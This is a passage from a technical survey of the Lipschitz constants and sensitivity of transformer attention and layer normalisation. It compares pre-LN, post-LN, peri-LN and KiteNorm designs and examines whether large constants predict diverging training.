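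The constant can actually grow in proportion to √n. Consider a head with unit matrices and 1,025 scalar tokens, the first equal to 10 and the rest equal to 5. Each token equal to 5 has a score of 50 with the first token and 25 with each of the rest, so nearly all of its weight goes to the first. The head therefore acts almost exactly like the copying head described earlier, with a sensitivity of about 32 in the Frobenius norm. Inputs like this exist for essentially any head. Castin and colleagues used them to prove that, when V is the identity, the constant is at least ½√(n − 1) for all n up to 1 + e^(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. They found γR² to be roughly 100 to 1,000 in the language models BERT and GPT-2, so no real sequence is long enough to reach this limit.

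The growth does stop eventually. Another bound does not depend on n at all:

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²).

With the measured values, the bound's exponential factor is at least 10⁸⁶, so the bound has no practical use for these models. Castin and colleagues point out that dividing an attention layer by this bound to make its constant 1 would badly limit what the layer can express on shorter sequences. Dividing by the √n bound is more promising if the sequence length is fixed, as it is for many image models.

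To test real inputs, they ran text from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles through BERT and GPT-2. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they took ten non-overlapping passages, recorded the vectors entering an attention layer, and computed the layer's local sensitivity at those vectors. They used power iteration because the Jacobian for 100 tokens has 76,800 rows and columns.

In BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, the sensitivity grew roughly like n^(1/4), which is a 2.7-fold increase from 2 to 100 tokens, compared with 7.1-fold for √n. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n. This is consistent with the bound because GPT-2's learned position vectors made the tokens entering attention larger in longer sequences, so R increased with n. The measurements cover only short sequences, so extending the n^(1/4) trend to the thousands of tokens that current models process would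 be a guess.

They then built adversarial inputs on the same principle as the 1,025-token example, and the sensitivity grew like √n. For the BERT models, the tokens in these inputs were about the same size as real ones. For the untrained GPT-2, the tokens had to be about 3.6 times larger than real ones to produce √n growth.

One proposed way to lower the worst case is to replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1, so the weights need not sum to 1. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) derive a Lipschitz bound that grows like R², and contrast it with the softmax's worst case, which grows like R² times an exponential of R². However, the sigmoid bound assumes a fixed limit on the scores, but the scores can grow like R². Suppose 8,103 scalar tokens all equal 3, with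 query, key and value matrices equal to 1 and the offset of −log n that the paper recommends. Every sigmoid weight is then ½, and moving all the tokens together by δ moves every output by about 40,500δ. Softmax attention has a sensitivity of 1 on the same input. So sigmoid attention also has an exponentially bad worst case when sequences are long enough. Ramapuram and colleagues note that their result does not describe the average case.

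### Bounds that use the attention weights

The bounds so far depend on the sizes of the tokens and matrices and ignore where the head is actually attending. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the local sensitivity of a head at a particular input X by

‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ‖M(pᵢ)‖).

All norms are spectral norms. P is the matrix of attention weights, pᵢ is its row for token i, and M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of the softmax when its output is p. The term with ‖P‖ accounts for changes in the values, and the term with M accounts for changes in the weights.

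They also prove a simple upper bound for the softmax part. If the two largest weights in a row are a and b, then ‖M(p)‖ is at most a(1 − a + b). The bound is ½ when two tokens share the weight equally, 0.18 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.001 for equal weights on 1,000 tokens, and 0 when one token has all the weight. On images passed through a large vision transformer (which treats image patches as tokens), the bound was on average 3.5% above the true value, compared with 85% for an earlier bound.

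Two extreme cases show how the formula works:

- If every token spreads its weight equally over all n tokens, ‖P‖ is 1 and ‖M‖ is 1/n. Since ‖X‖² is at most nR², the factors of n cancel, and the bound is ‖W_V‖(1 + 2R²‖A‖) at any length.
- If every token puts all its weight on the same token, the M term vanishes, but ‖P‖ is √n. This is the copying example again.

When attention is concentrated, the weights therefore become insensitive to the input, but the head as a whole may still be sensitive. Between these extremes, the bound can be looser than the one from Castin and colleagues, because ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n. On 5,000 images with 196 tokens each, though, it was tighter than every earlier bound Yudin and colleagues compared it with. A variant of their proof also gives the bound ‖W_V‖√n(1 + 2R²‖A‖), which is between 1.2 and 1.7 times smaller than the one from Castin and colleagues.

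JaSMin (Jacobian softmax norm minimisation) is a training penalty based on this estimate. For each head, it adds to the loss the logarithm of the largest value of a(1 − a + b) across the rows. This pushes attention towards very even or very concentrated weights. For example, if the estimate is at most 0.09, the largest weight in the row must be either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. A second version penalises the ratio of this estimate to a similar one for a smaller singular value, which favours even weights.

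The next table gives the accuracy of a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The attacks try to cause mistakes by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 or 2/255 of its range.

| Training | Original images | PGD attack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.05% | 13.11% | 2.10% |
| JaSMin, direct version | 88.83% | 18.90% | 3.62% |
| JaSMin, ratio version | 91.08% | 15.47% | 2.45% |

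The penalty also considerably reduced the whole model's local sensitivity on test images, while a rival penalty on the weight matrices hardly changed the average. This supports the claim that the attention weights matter for sensitivity. But the gain in robustness is small, as attacks still fool the model on more than 80% of images. The ratio version does not carry over directly to language models, because the first few tokens have too few earlier tokens to attend to, which makes the penalty infinite.

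Low sensitivity can slow the training of the query and key matrices. Yudin and colleagues show that the gradients of these matrices are bounded by a multiple of the same maxᵢ‖M(pᵢ)‖. The matrices therefore receive almost no gradient when every row has attention weights that are nearly uniform over many tokens or concentrated almost entirely on one.

### The exact sensitivity of the softmax

Emadi instead measures a change in the scores by its largest absolute entry and the resulting change in the softmax weights by the sum of its absolute entries. These norms suit attention because all the scores can change at once, and the total change in the weights limits how far the weighted average can move.

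With these norms, the operator norm of the softmax's Jacobian is exactly θ(p)/τ. The temperature τ divides the scores before the softmax and is normally 1, and

θ(p) = 4 · max over S of p(S)(1 − p(S)),

where S is any set of tokens and p(S) is their total weight. The proof is short. The total change in the weights is a convex function of the change in the scores, so the worst change raises or lowers every score by the full amount allowed. Let S be the set of tokens whose scores go up by a small ε. Each weight pⱼ in S rises by 2pⱼ(1 − p(S))ε/τ, and each weight outside S falls by 2pⱼp(S)ε/τ. The absolute changes add up to 4p(S)(1 − p(S))ε/τ, and the worst case uses the best choice of S.

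The product p(S)(1 − p(S)) is largest when S holds half the weight, so θ measures how evenly we can split the weight into two groups. For weights (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), the first two tokens hold half, so θ = 1, its maximum. If one token has a weight of 0.9, the most even split separates it from the rest, so θ = 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, however the remaining 0.1 is divided.

A moderately concentrated distribution is therefore about as sensitive as a uniform one. Emadi proves that θ is at least 1 − a², where a is the largest weight, and equals 4a(1 − a) once a reaches ½, so θ falls below 0.75 only when one token has more than three quarters of the weight. In Emadi's early training runs of 774-million-parameter models, θ was close to 1 for at least half of the sampled rows in every layer examined, even as attention became more concentrated.

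For equal weights on 1,000 tokens, θ is 1, while the spectral norm of the same Jacobian is 0.001. If half of the scores rise by ε and half fall by ε, each weight changes by only ε/1,000, but the sizes of the thousand changes add up to ε. The spectral norm instead compares Euclidean lengths, which are ε/√1,000 for the change in weights and √1,000·ε for the change in scores. In the bound from Yudin and colleagues, the factor ‖X‖², which can grow with n, makes up for the small spectral norm.

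### The value path and the weight path

The identity for θ leads to a bound on a whole attention head in the max-token norm. Suppose every token has root-mean-square size at most B, so its Euclidean length is at most B√d, and every token moves by a root-mean-square distance of at most δ.

1. In the value path, the weights stay fixed and the values move. Each value moves by at most ‖W_V‖δ√d, and an average of the values moves no further than that.
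2. In the weight path, the values stay fixed and the weights move. A score is a query times a key divided by √d_k, and either factor can move, so each score changes by at most 2dBδ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√d_k.
3. The total change in a token's weights is at most θ/τ times the change in its scores, where θ is the largest value for any row.
4. Each value has a length of at most ‖W_V‖B√d, so the output moves by at most the total change in the weights times this length.

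Adding the two paths and dividing by δ√d gives a bound on the head's local sensitivity:

‖W_V‖ (1 + (θ/τ) · (2dB²/√d_k) · ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖).

For several heads, Emadi adds up their bounds and multiplies the sum by the norm of the output matrix. Setting θ to 1 gives a Lipschitz bound for all inputs of size at most B.

On the tokens (0, 10, −10), θ is 8/9 and the bound is about 179. The true sensitivity in this norm is about 68, the sum of the first output's derivatives with respect to the three tokens (67, 1/3 and 1/3), so the bound is about 2.6 times the true sensitivity. For a head with realistic dimensions, d = 768 and d_k = 64, the weight path has a coefficient of 192 even if B, θ and all the matrix norms are 1, compared with 1 for the value path. The formula includes the model's width but not the sequence length.

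### Why some bounds depend on sequence length

The results for different norms and input sets look inconsistent until we put them side by side.

| Attention | Inputs | Norm | Growth of the bound with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Any | Any p-norm | No finite bound |
| Distance, shared matrix | Any | Largest entry | log n |
| Distance, shared matrix | Any | Euclidean | √n·log n |
| Dot product | Limited size | Frobenius | √n |
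| Dot product | Limited size | Max-token | None |

As with the copying head, the √n factor comes from the Frobenius norm. Converting Emadi's bound to that norm gives the √n growth that Castin and colleagues proved to be the worst case. The input with one token at 10 and 1,024 at 5 has a sensitivity of about 32 in the Frobenius norm and about 1 in the max-token norm.

The log n arises instead because distance-based attention accepts tokens of any size, and in a longer sequence the attended tokens can be further apart and still hold a large share of the weight. If token size is limited, the spread is limited at every sequence length, and the logarithmic growth stops. A Lipschitz constant independent of sequence length therefore needs both a norm that takes the maximum over tokens and a limit on the spread of the tokens that a head attends to.

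### Dividing the scores by d_k

The factor of d in the weight path comes from the usual scaling of the scores. Suppose every query, key and value has d_k entries and a root-mean-square size of at most 1, and so a Euclidean length of at most √d_k. The dot product of a query and a key can then be as large as d_k, and dividing by √d_k leaves scores of up to √d_k. Dividing by d_k instead keeps every score between −1 and 1.

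With this scaling, attention is 1-Lipschitz in its queries, its keys and its values separately:

- If the queries move by a root-mean-square distance of at most δ, each score changes by at most (δ√d_k)(√d_k)/d_k = δ. The total change in each token's weights is at most θδ, which is at most δ. The values have size at most 1, so the output moves by at most δ.
- The same calculation applies if the keys move.
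- If the values move, the output is an average of them and moves by at most δ.

With the usual division by √d_k, the same argument gives a constant of √d_k for queries and keys, or 8 when d_k = 64. In self-attention, one input produces the queries, keys and values, so a change in the input can change all three at once, and their effects add up to a bound of 3. The constant is 1 only if we measure the change in the input as the sum of the changes in queries, keys and values.

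The condition on size holds if the tokens entering attention have a root-mean-square size of at most 1 and the query, key and value matrices have a norm of at most 1 in the root-mean-square sense. Newhouse and colleagues limit this matrix norm.

The drawback is that attention cannot be sharp. With all scores between −1 and 1, a token can give one of 1,000 tokens at most e²/(e² + 999) of its weight, or about 0.7%. With the usual scaling and 64 entries, that weight can exceed 99.9%. Putting half of the weight on one of 1,000 tokens requires a gap of log 999, or about 6.9, between that token's score and the others. Larger query and key matrices can provide this gap, but they raise the bound on the weight path from 2 to 6.9 and the bound on the whole head from 3 to 7.9.

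## Layer normalisation and the bound for a whole layer

Layer normalisation supplies the limit on token size that attention needs. For a token vector x, it computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √(variance of the entries of x + ε).

Here μ is the mean of the entries, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain γ and bias β are learned vectors that start at 1 and 0. If ε is negligible, the tokens (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

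The centred and rescaled vector has a root-mean-square size of at most 1. Emadi uses this to prove that the output's size is at most the largest absolute gain plus the largest absolute bias, however large the input token is. This limit is 1 at the start of training. Attention then receives only bounded inputs, on which it has a finite Lipschitz constant. The limit can change during training, and the bound on attention's Lipschitz constant grows roughly with its square. If the limit rises from 1 to 3, Emadi's bound for a head with d = 768, d_k = 64 and matrix norms of 1 rises from 193 to 1,729.

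### The constant of layer normalisation

Layer normalisation also has a Lipschitz constant of its own. Its Jacobian is

(1/σ) · diag(γ) · (I − 11ᵀ/d − x̂x̂ᵀ/d),

where 1 is the vector of ones and x̂ = (x − μ)/σ. With all gains equal to 1, the effect of a small change in x depends on its direction:

- Adding the same number to every entry does not change the output.
- Stretching the token about its mean changes the output by a factor of only ε/σ³, which is tiny unless σ is close to √ε.
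- A change in any other direction moves the output 1/σ times as far.

The local sensitivity is therefore exactly 1/σ for tokens with at least three entries, which *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) also proves. With unequal gains, it is at most the largest gain divided by σ. Since σ is at least √ε, the Lipschitz constant is at most the largest gain divided by √ε. If the gain is 1, this bound is about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. If ε = 0, layer normalisation has no Lipschitz constant.

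The worst case is a token whose entries are all equal. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the token (100, 100, 100) becomes (0, 0, 0), and (100.001, 100, 99.999) becomes about (0.306, 0, −0.306), so changes of 0.001 grow 306-fold. RMSNorm, a common variant that divides by the root-mean-square size without subtracting the mean, is not sensitive at (100, 100, 100). Its worst case is the zero vector, where its constant is also the gain divided by √ε.

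### The sensitivity at ordinary inputs

Most tokens are far from this worst case. The local sensitivity is about 1 for a token whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.05 when the standard deviation is 20. It depends on the spread of the entries rather than the length of the vector. Normalisation acts on each token separately, so the token with the smallest spread determines the sensitivity for the whole sequence. Measurements on a full pre-LN block in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) show the same relationship between spread and sensitivity.

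The spread can be small at the start of training. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, point out that the usual initialisation draws the entries of the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) with a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)). For d = 1,024, that is 0.02, so the first normalisation has a sensitivity of about 50. They estimate that a pre-LN feed-forward block then has a local sensitivity of at most

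1 + (s₁s₂/σ)(√d + √d_ff)²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the entries in its two weight matrices and d_ff is its inner width. The estimate assumes normally distributed weights and ignores the activation function. Common implementations also divide the second matrix by √(2N) at initialisation, where N is the number of layers. With 24 layers and d_ff = 4,096, the limit is about 27 for the first layers. Multiplying the embeddings by √d, as the original transformer did, raises their standard deviation to 0.63 and lowers the limit to about 1.8.

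### The bound for a whole layer

A pre-LN layer computes Z = X + attention(LN(X)), followed by Z + feed-forward(LN(Z)). The composition and addition rules give the bound

(1 + L_LN · L_attention)(1 + L_LN · L_feed-forward).

L_LN is the largest gain divided by √ε, and L_attention is the Lipschitz constant of attention in the max-token norm for inputs within the size limit. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) contains the corresponding product for a network of any depth, with a factor of the form 1 + C/√ε for each block.

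Suppose ε = 10⁻⁵, the gains are 1 and both branches have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each block then has a bound of 317, and each layer a bound of 317², or about 10⁵. For 24 layers the bound is about 10¹²⁰, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for the same blocks without layer normalisation. Normalisation makes the Lipschitz constant of attention finite, but it multiplies the bound for the network by more than 10¹⁰⁵.

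A bound of 10¹²⁰ gives no useful information about this network, because a simpler argument gives a tighter bound in every practical case. Suppose the branches and normalisations have no bias terms, so a branch maps zero to zero. Each branch receives tokens of size at most 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its output also has size at most 1, and its outputs for two inputs differ by at most 2. After 48 blocks, the hidden states (the vectors passed from layer to layer) can differ by at most their initial distance plus 96. The Lipschitz bound is tighter only when the two inputs are less than about 10⁻¹¹⁸ apart, which is far below the smallest positive number in the 32-bit format, about 10⁻⁴⁵.

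The bound can also change while the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose we multiply the embeddings and the last matrix of every branch by 10. The hidden states become 10 times larger, but the layer normalisations divide this factor out, apart from the effect of ε. If there is also a normalisation before the final prediction layer, the predictions stay the same. But every branch constant is now 10 times larger, so the bound rises by a factor of about 10⁴⁸.

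The bound assumes the worst possible token at every block. The next table instead assumes that every token entering a normalisation has a spread of at least σ, again with gains and branch constants of 1. Its entries bound the local sensitivity at such inputs, not the Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

| Smallest σ | Sensitivity of the normalisation | Limit for one layer | Limit for 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
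| 0.003 (no spread, ε = 10⁻⁵) | 316 | 10⁵ | 10¹²⁰ |
| 0.02 | 50 | 2,600 | 10⁸² |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 97 |

The row for 0.02 is pessimistic for a whole network, because the spread usually grows as the branches add their outputs.

### Pre-LN and post-LN

A post-LN layer normalises after each addition, so for every layer after the first, the previous layer's normalisation already limits the size of the input. Emadi's bound for such a layer is

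L_LN² (1 + L_attention)(1 + L_feed-forward).

In the example, this is 4 × 10⁵ per layer, compared with 10⁵ for pre-LN. The two designs train very differently, but these bounds don't explain why. The Jacobians are more informative. If J_f is the Jacobian of the branch and J_LN that of the normalisation, the two blocks have the Jacobians

pre-LN: I + J_f J_LN

post-LN: J_LN (I + J_f).

Multiplying out the pre-LN Jacobians of many blocks gives a sum that contains the identity matrix I as a separate term, which carries the gradient from the last block to the first unchanged. In the post-LN product, every term contains the Jacobians of all the normalisations. Each of these Jacobians removes the direction in which all entries change equally and scales the others by at most the gain divided by σ.

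The identity term does not guarantee a large gradient, because the other terms can cancel it. Emadi gives the example of a chain of blocks that act on a single number and alternately compute x + ax and x − ax. Each pair of blocks multiplies the gradient by 1 − a². If a = 0.5, the gradient falls to 0.001 of its original size after 48 blocks, even though the expansion still contains the identity. The identity term helps when the branches are not very sensitive, because the other terms are then too small to cancel it.

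Post-LN gradients don't necessarily vanish either, even though the identity term is missing. Suppose the token entering a post-LN block has a standard deviation of 1, and the branch adds an uncorrelated vector of the same size. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the normalisation multiplies the skip path by about 0.71. After 48 blocks, the term that contains only normalisations has shrunk to 6 × 10⁻⁸. But if each branch rotates its input by a quarter turn, the map x + f(x) stretches every difference by √2, which exactly cancels the normalisation's scaling. Differences in almost all directions then keep their full size through the stack. Emadi proves that the normalisation-only term shrinks geometrically if the gain divided by σ stays below 1 by a fixed margin at every layer. The proof doesn't cover the terms that include the branches, and Emadi's experiments don't test the condition.

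Those experiments used 36-layer models with 774 million parameters, trained for 2,000 steps with three random seeds per design. All three pre-LN runs reached a loss of about 4.5. One post-LN run reached 4.98, and the other two stalled near 7.67 from around step 250. In the stalled runs, the gradients of the first 34 layers were at most 7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.04 in the last layer, as we would expect from vanishing gradients. The post-LN runs also had more gradient spikes (steps whose gradient norm was more than twice the recent median), with 35 per run against 9 for pre-LN. Some spikes occurred at the same step in both designs, probably because all runs saw the data in the same order. Emadi does not claim to have found the cause of the gap. The stalled runs did not diverge, so a test that checks only for exploding losses would miss this failure.

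### How hidden states and gradients grow

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, compared pre-LN with peri-LN, which normalises both the input and the output of each branch:

x + LN(f(LN(x))).

The open models OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use peri-LN. Kan and colleagues left post-LN out of their analysis because other placements have replaced it in modern models.

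In a peri-LN network, the second normalisation limits how much each branch can add to the hidden state. Over D layers, the size of the hidden state can grow by at most 2D times the sum of the largest gain and the largest bias. With 24 layers, gains of 1 and no bias, the limit is 48. The size therefore grows at most linearly with depth, and the variance at most quadratically.

For pre-LN, Kan and colleagues treat training as an optimal control problem, in which the branches steer the hidden states towards final values that give a low loss. The loss depends only on the final values, so the objective does not penalise large branch outputs along the way, and solutions with arbitrarily large outputs can be optimal. They do not show that training finds such solutions. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, makes the problem well defined, and they prove that the hidden states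 are then bounded by (1 + C)^D, where C depends on the strength of the decay.

This exponential limit is loose. A pre-LN branch also receives inputs of limited size, so a branch with fixed weights can add at most a fixed amount, and hidden states grow at most linearly with depth if the weight norms are similar across layers. Exponential growth requires weights that get larger from layer to layer. In a trained pre-LN model with 1.5 billion parameters, Kan and colleagues measured growth below the exponential limit, although they cite earlier work that observed exponential growth. The practical difference is that the limit for pre-LN depends on all the weight matrices in the branches, while the limit for peri-LN depends only on the gains and biases of the output normalisations, which training can also increase.

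The same difference affects gradients. In a pre-LN branch, doubling the last matrix doubles the branch's output and its local sensitivity. In peri-LN, the output normalisation cancels the factor of 2, so the sensitivity stays the same. Kan and colleagues tested both designs on a model with 124 million parameters, with five runs per setting, and counted how many runs diverged within 20,000 steps.

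| Placement | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Peri-LN | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All five runs without any normalisation also diverged, even with weight decay. With only five runs, the difference between one failure and none could easily be chance, but four failures in ten runs, compared with none for peri-LN, is moderate evidence that peri-LN is more stable.

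The Lipschitz bounds rank the two designs in the opposite order. A peri-LN branch contains two normalisations, so the bound for its block is 1 + L_LN² · L_f. In the example with branch constants of 1, this gives about 10⁵ per block and 10²⁴⁰ for 48 blocks, roughly the square of the pre-LN bound. The second normalisation is extremely sensitive when a branch output has almost no spread, and the bound must cover this case even if it never occurs.

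Kan and colleagues also multiplied every branch by 0.1, which reduces the growth of the hidden states and the sensitivity of each block. In the 124-million-parameter model, this lowered the validation loss of pre-LN from 5.43, in an unstable run, to 3.13. Peri-LN reached 3.12 without the factor and 3.10 with it. For the models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the losses of all four combinations of normalisation and scaling were within 0.02 of each other. Peri-LN with the factor had the lowest loss at every size, but the gain is small when pre-LN trains stably.

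### Controlling the variance in post-LN

Post-LN has recently regained attention. In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) start from the bound on the normalisation's Jacobian, which is the largest gain divided by the spread σ. In a post-LN network this factor multiplies the whole gradient, so a large spread before the normalisation can make the gradient vanish. In a 12-layer post-LN model with a high learning rate, they found that the spread tended to grow at the same time as rank collapse, in which different tokens' vectors all turn towards the same direction.

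For a network with N layers, and so 2N blocks, each KiteNorm block computes

LN(x + f(LN(x)) / 2N).

The design has three features besides the outer normalisation:

- Dividing the branch by 2N keeps the sum close to x, so its spread stays close to 1. In the 12-layer model, a small enough factor reversed the rank collapse before the run diverged.
- The inner normalisation seems redundant, because x has already been through one. It lets the network learn one scale for the skip path and another for the branch's input. KiteNorm also uses a single number for each gain and bias instead of a vector.
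- A penalty added to the loss equals the amount by which the variance before the outer normalisation exceeds 1, averaged over tokens and blocks. It is zero as long as the variance stays below 1.

An earlier post-LN method, KEEL, multiplies the skip path by 2N instead of dividing the branch. The output is the same apart from the effect of ε, because normalisation removes any common factor. But the variance before normalisation is then far above 1, so the penalty would not work.

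Trochelmann and colleagues trained models of different depths at several learning rates. The table gives each design's best perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Design | 48 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| KiteNorm | 19.08 | 16.19 |
| Pre-LN, inputs scaled down with depth | 19.83 | 17.13 |
| Pre-LN, smaller initial weights (as in GPT-2) | 20.24 | 16.76 |
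| KEEL | 20.32 | 16.89 |
| Peri-LN | 21.37 | – |
| Ordinary post-LN | 24.81 | – |

Trochelmann and colleagues got worse results with peri-LN than Kan and colleagues, who found it about as good as pre-LN. Trochelmann and colleagues observed rank collapse in their peri-LN models, which did not scale the branches down. Scaling the branches by 0.1 might have narrowed the gap.

In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, KiteNorm reached a perplexity of 14.93, compared with 15.46 for pre-LN, each at its best learning rate. KiteNorm's advantage appeared at moderate and high learning rates. At 0.005, pre-LN diverged and KiteNorm reached 16.05. At 0.0002, the lowest rate tested, pre-LN was better, with 16.04 against KiteNorm's 17.39.

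Without the variance penalty, a run of the deepest KiteNorm model (96 layers) diverged late in training at a learning rate of 0.005, the rate at which the full design had its best result. Adding the penalty to a pre-LN model made training less stable. The factor 1/σ may explain the difference, although Trochelmann and colleagues did not test this. In pre-LN, a smaller spread makes the normalisation before each branch more sensitive, whereas in post-LN a larger spread shrinks the gradient. They note that their analysis does not rule out vanishing gradients and that they tested no model larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

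KiteNorm illustrates the gap between global and local sensitivity. Suppose again that branch constants and gains are 1. If every vector entering a normalisation has a standard deviation of 1, the local sensitivity of a 48-layer model is at most (1 + 1/96)⁹⁶, or about 2.7. The Lipschitz bound for the same model, with the ε of 10⁻⁶ that Trochelmann and colleagues used, is more than 10³⁸⁹.

### Centring without dividing

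Some applications need a bound that holds for every possible input, such as a guarantee that no small change to an image can alter its classification. Layer normalisation multiplies this bound by a factor of 1/√ε at every block. The vision transformer *LipsFormer* (2023) replaces it with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean and applies a gain and a bias but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean never increases the distance between two vectors, so CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on ε and is close to the largest gain. *LipShiFT* (2025), an image classifier with provable robustness, also uses CenterNorm.

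Without the division, however, the tokens that reach attention can be arbitrarily large, so dot-product attention again has no Lipschitz constant. A network with CenterNorm therefore also needs a different form of attention. As Luo and colleagues describe, *LipsFormer* scores queries and keys by their cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths.

Increasing ε also lowers the constant while keeping the limit on token size. With ε = 1 and a gain of 1, the Lipschitz constant of layer normalisation is 1. But the normalisation then no longer enlarges small tokens, although it still shrinks large ones. A token with a standard deviation of 0.02 stays at 0.02, whereas with ε = 10⁻⁵ its standard deviation rises to 0.99.

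## Do large Lipschitz constants predict diverging training?

The case for linking large Lipschitz constants to diverging training rests on three premises:

1. Large constants allow activations and gradients to grow as they pass through the layers.
2. Large constants allow a small change in the weights to move the output a long way. This raises the curvature of the loss, and high curvature lowers the largest safe learning rate.
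3. Training runs with large constants are therefore the ones that diverge.

The first two are mathematical statements about what can happen. Only experiments can support the third.

### Growth through the layers

Lipschitz constants multiply across layers, so large ones allow exponential growth but don't cause it. In the earlier example with 48 residual blocks, networks with identical branch constants can multiply the difference between two inputs by anything from 0 to 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

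Sensitivity also differs from size. A run diverges when its activations, gradients or loss become too large, but a Lipschitz constant limits only how much outputs can differ for a given difference in inputs. For example, sin(1000x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but its output stays between −1 and 1. The output of x + 1,000,000 is very large for x near 0, though its constant is only 1.

Like the sine, dot-product attention can be very sensitive to its input without producing a large output. Each head averages value vectors, so its output can't be longer than the longest of them, however sensitive the attention weights are. Kim and colleagues passed random inputs with one token at zero through trained layers of dot-product and distance-based attention, and the outputs of dot-product attention had a much wider range. They attribute this to the large Jacobian of dot-product attention at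 such inputs, and say that it leads to unstable training. But sensitive weights can't push an average outside the range of the values, so the wide range must come from large value and output matrices, which would widen it even if the attention weights were constant.

Large activations don't imply divergence either. Newhouse and colleagues' baseline, an ordinary transformer, trained normally even though its largest activation was 148,480 on a sample of 393,000 tokens. Their weight-capped model with the same loss had a largest activation of 160.

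### From weight changes to the learning rate

To derive the second premise, suppose the loss near its minimum is ½λw² for a single weight w. Gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w by (1 − ηλ)w at each step, which brings w closer to zero only if ηλ is below 2. With many weights, λ becomes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature, and the largest stable learning rate is 2/λ.

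Ramasinghe and colleagues connect the curvature to Lipschitz constants as follows.

- Let z be the network's logits and J_θ their Jacobian with respect to the weights. A small change δ in the weights moves the logits by at most ‖J_θ‖‖δ‖.
- A change to the weights of one block reaches the logits only through the blocks above it. The size of J_θ is therefore at most a constant C times the product of the blocks' local sensitivities.
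- The Hessian of the loss is a sum of two terms, averaged over the training examples:

H = J_θᵀ A J_θ + Σ (∂loss/∂z_k) ∇²z_k.

A is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits, and the sum runs over the logits z_k. The largest eigenvalue of the first term, called the Gauss–Newton term, is at most ‖A‖ times the largest ‖J_θ‖². For the standard cross-entropy loss, A is the Jacobian of the softmax, so its spectral norm is at most ½.

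If we ignore the second term, the curvature is at most ½(C × product of sensitivities)². Doubling the product quadruples this bound and cuts the guaranteed safe learning rate to a quarter.

The constant C depends on activation size. If a matrix W multiplies a vector x, changing W by δW changes the output by δW·x, so the effect is proportional to the length of x. Keeping activations small therefore makes the output less sensitive to the weights, even if the input–output Lipschitz constants stay the same.

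### The limit and the actual curvature

A network that acts on a single number shows how far the actual curvature can be below its limit. Let each of 48 blocks compute x + ax, where a is the block's own weight. The input is 1, the loss is ½(z − y)², and the target y equals the current output z, so the second term of the Hessian is zero. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is z/(1 + a), so the curvature is exactly 48z²/(1 + a)².

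| Every weight a | Lipschitz bound | Lipschitz constant | Curvature | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 97 | 370,000 | 0.000005 |
| −0.1 | 97 | 0.006 | 0.0024 | 830 |

The learning rates are valid only where the loss is close to quadratic, but the comparison doesn't depend on that. Both networks have branch constants of 0.1, and therefore the same Lipschitz bound, but their curvatures differ by a factor of about 150 million.

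Ramasinghe and colleagues are inconsistent about whether curvature increases with depth. After deriving the limit, they write that it does, but in the remarks that follow they concede that an upper limit can't establish this. In a corollary in their appendix, they combine the same upper limits and again conclude that greater depth raises the curvature and shrinks the margin of stability. The second network in the table is a counterexample. Doubling its depth to 96 blocks raises the bound from 97 to about 9,400, while the curvature falls from 0.0024 to 0.0000002. Their proof also covers only the Gauss–Newton term, although they state the result for the whole Hessian.

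Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so stability depends on the curvature after the same rescaling. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, the threshold for the learning rate times the rescaled curvature is 2(1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 38 instead of 2. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that the rescaled curvature depends on depth in the same way as the raw curvature, up to constant factors. But those factors are the smallest and largest of the gradient estimates, which can be orders of magnitude apart and change with the gradients. If the logits become ten times more sensitive to the weights, the gradients grow tenfold and the Gauss–Newton term a hundredfold, so the rescaled curvature grows only about tenfold.

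Training doesn't always diverge after crossing the threshold. Ramasinghe and colleagues describe earlier findings that gradient descent on a full dataset tends to approach the point where the learning rate times the curvature is about 2 and stay near it for a long time. Researchers call this the edge of stability. The learning rate therefore partly determines the curvature, so we can't choose a safe learning rate by treating curvature as a fixed property of the architecture.

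### Measuring the curvature during training

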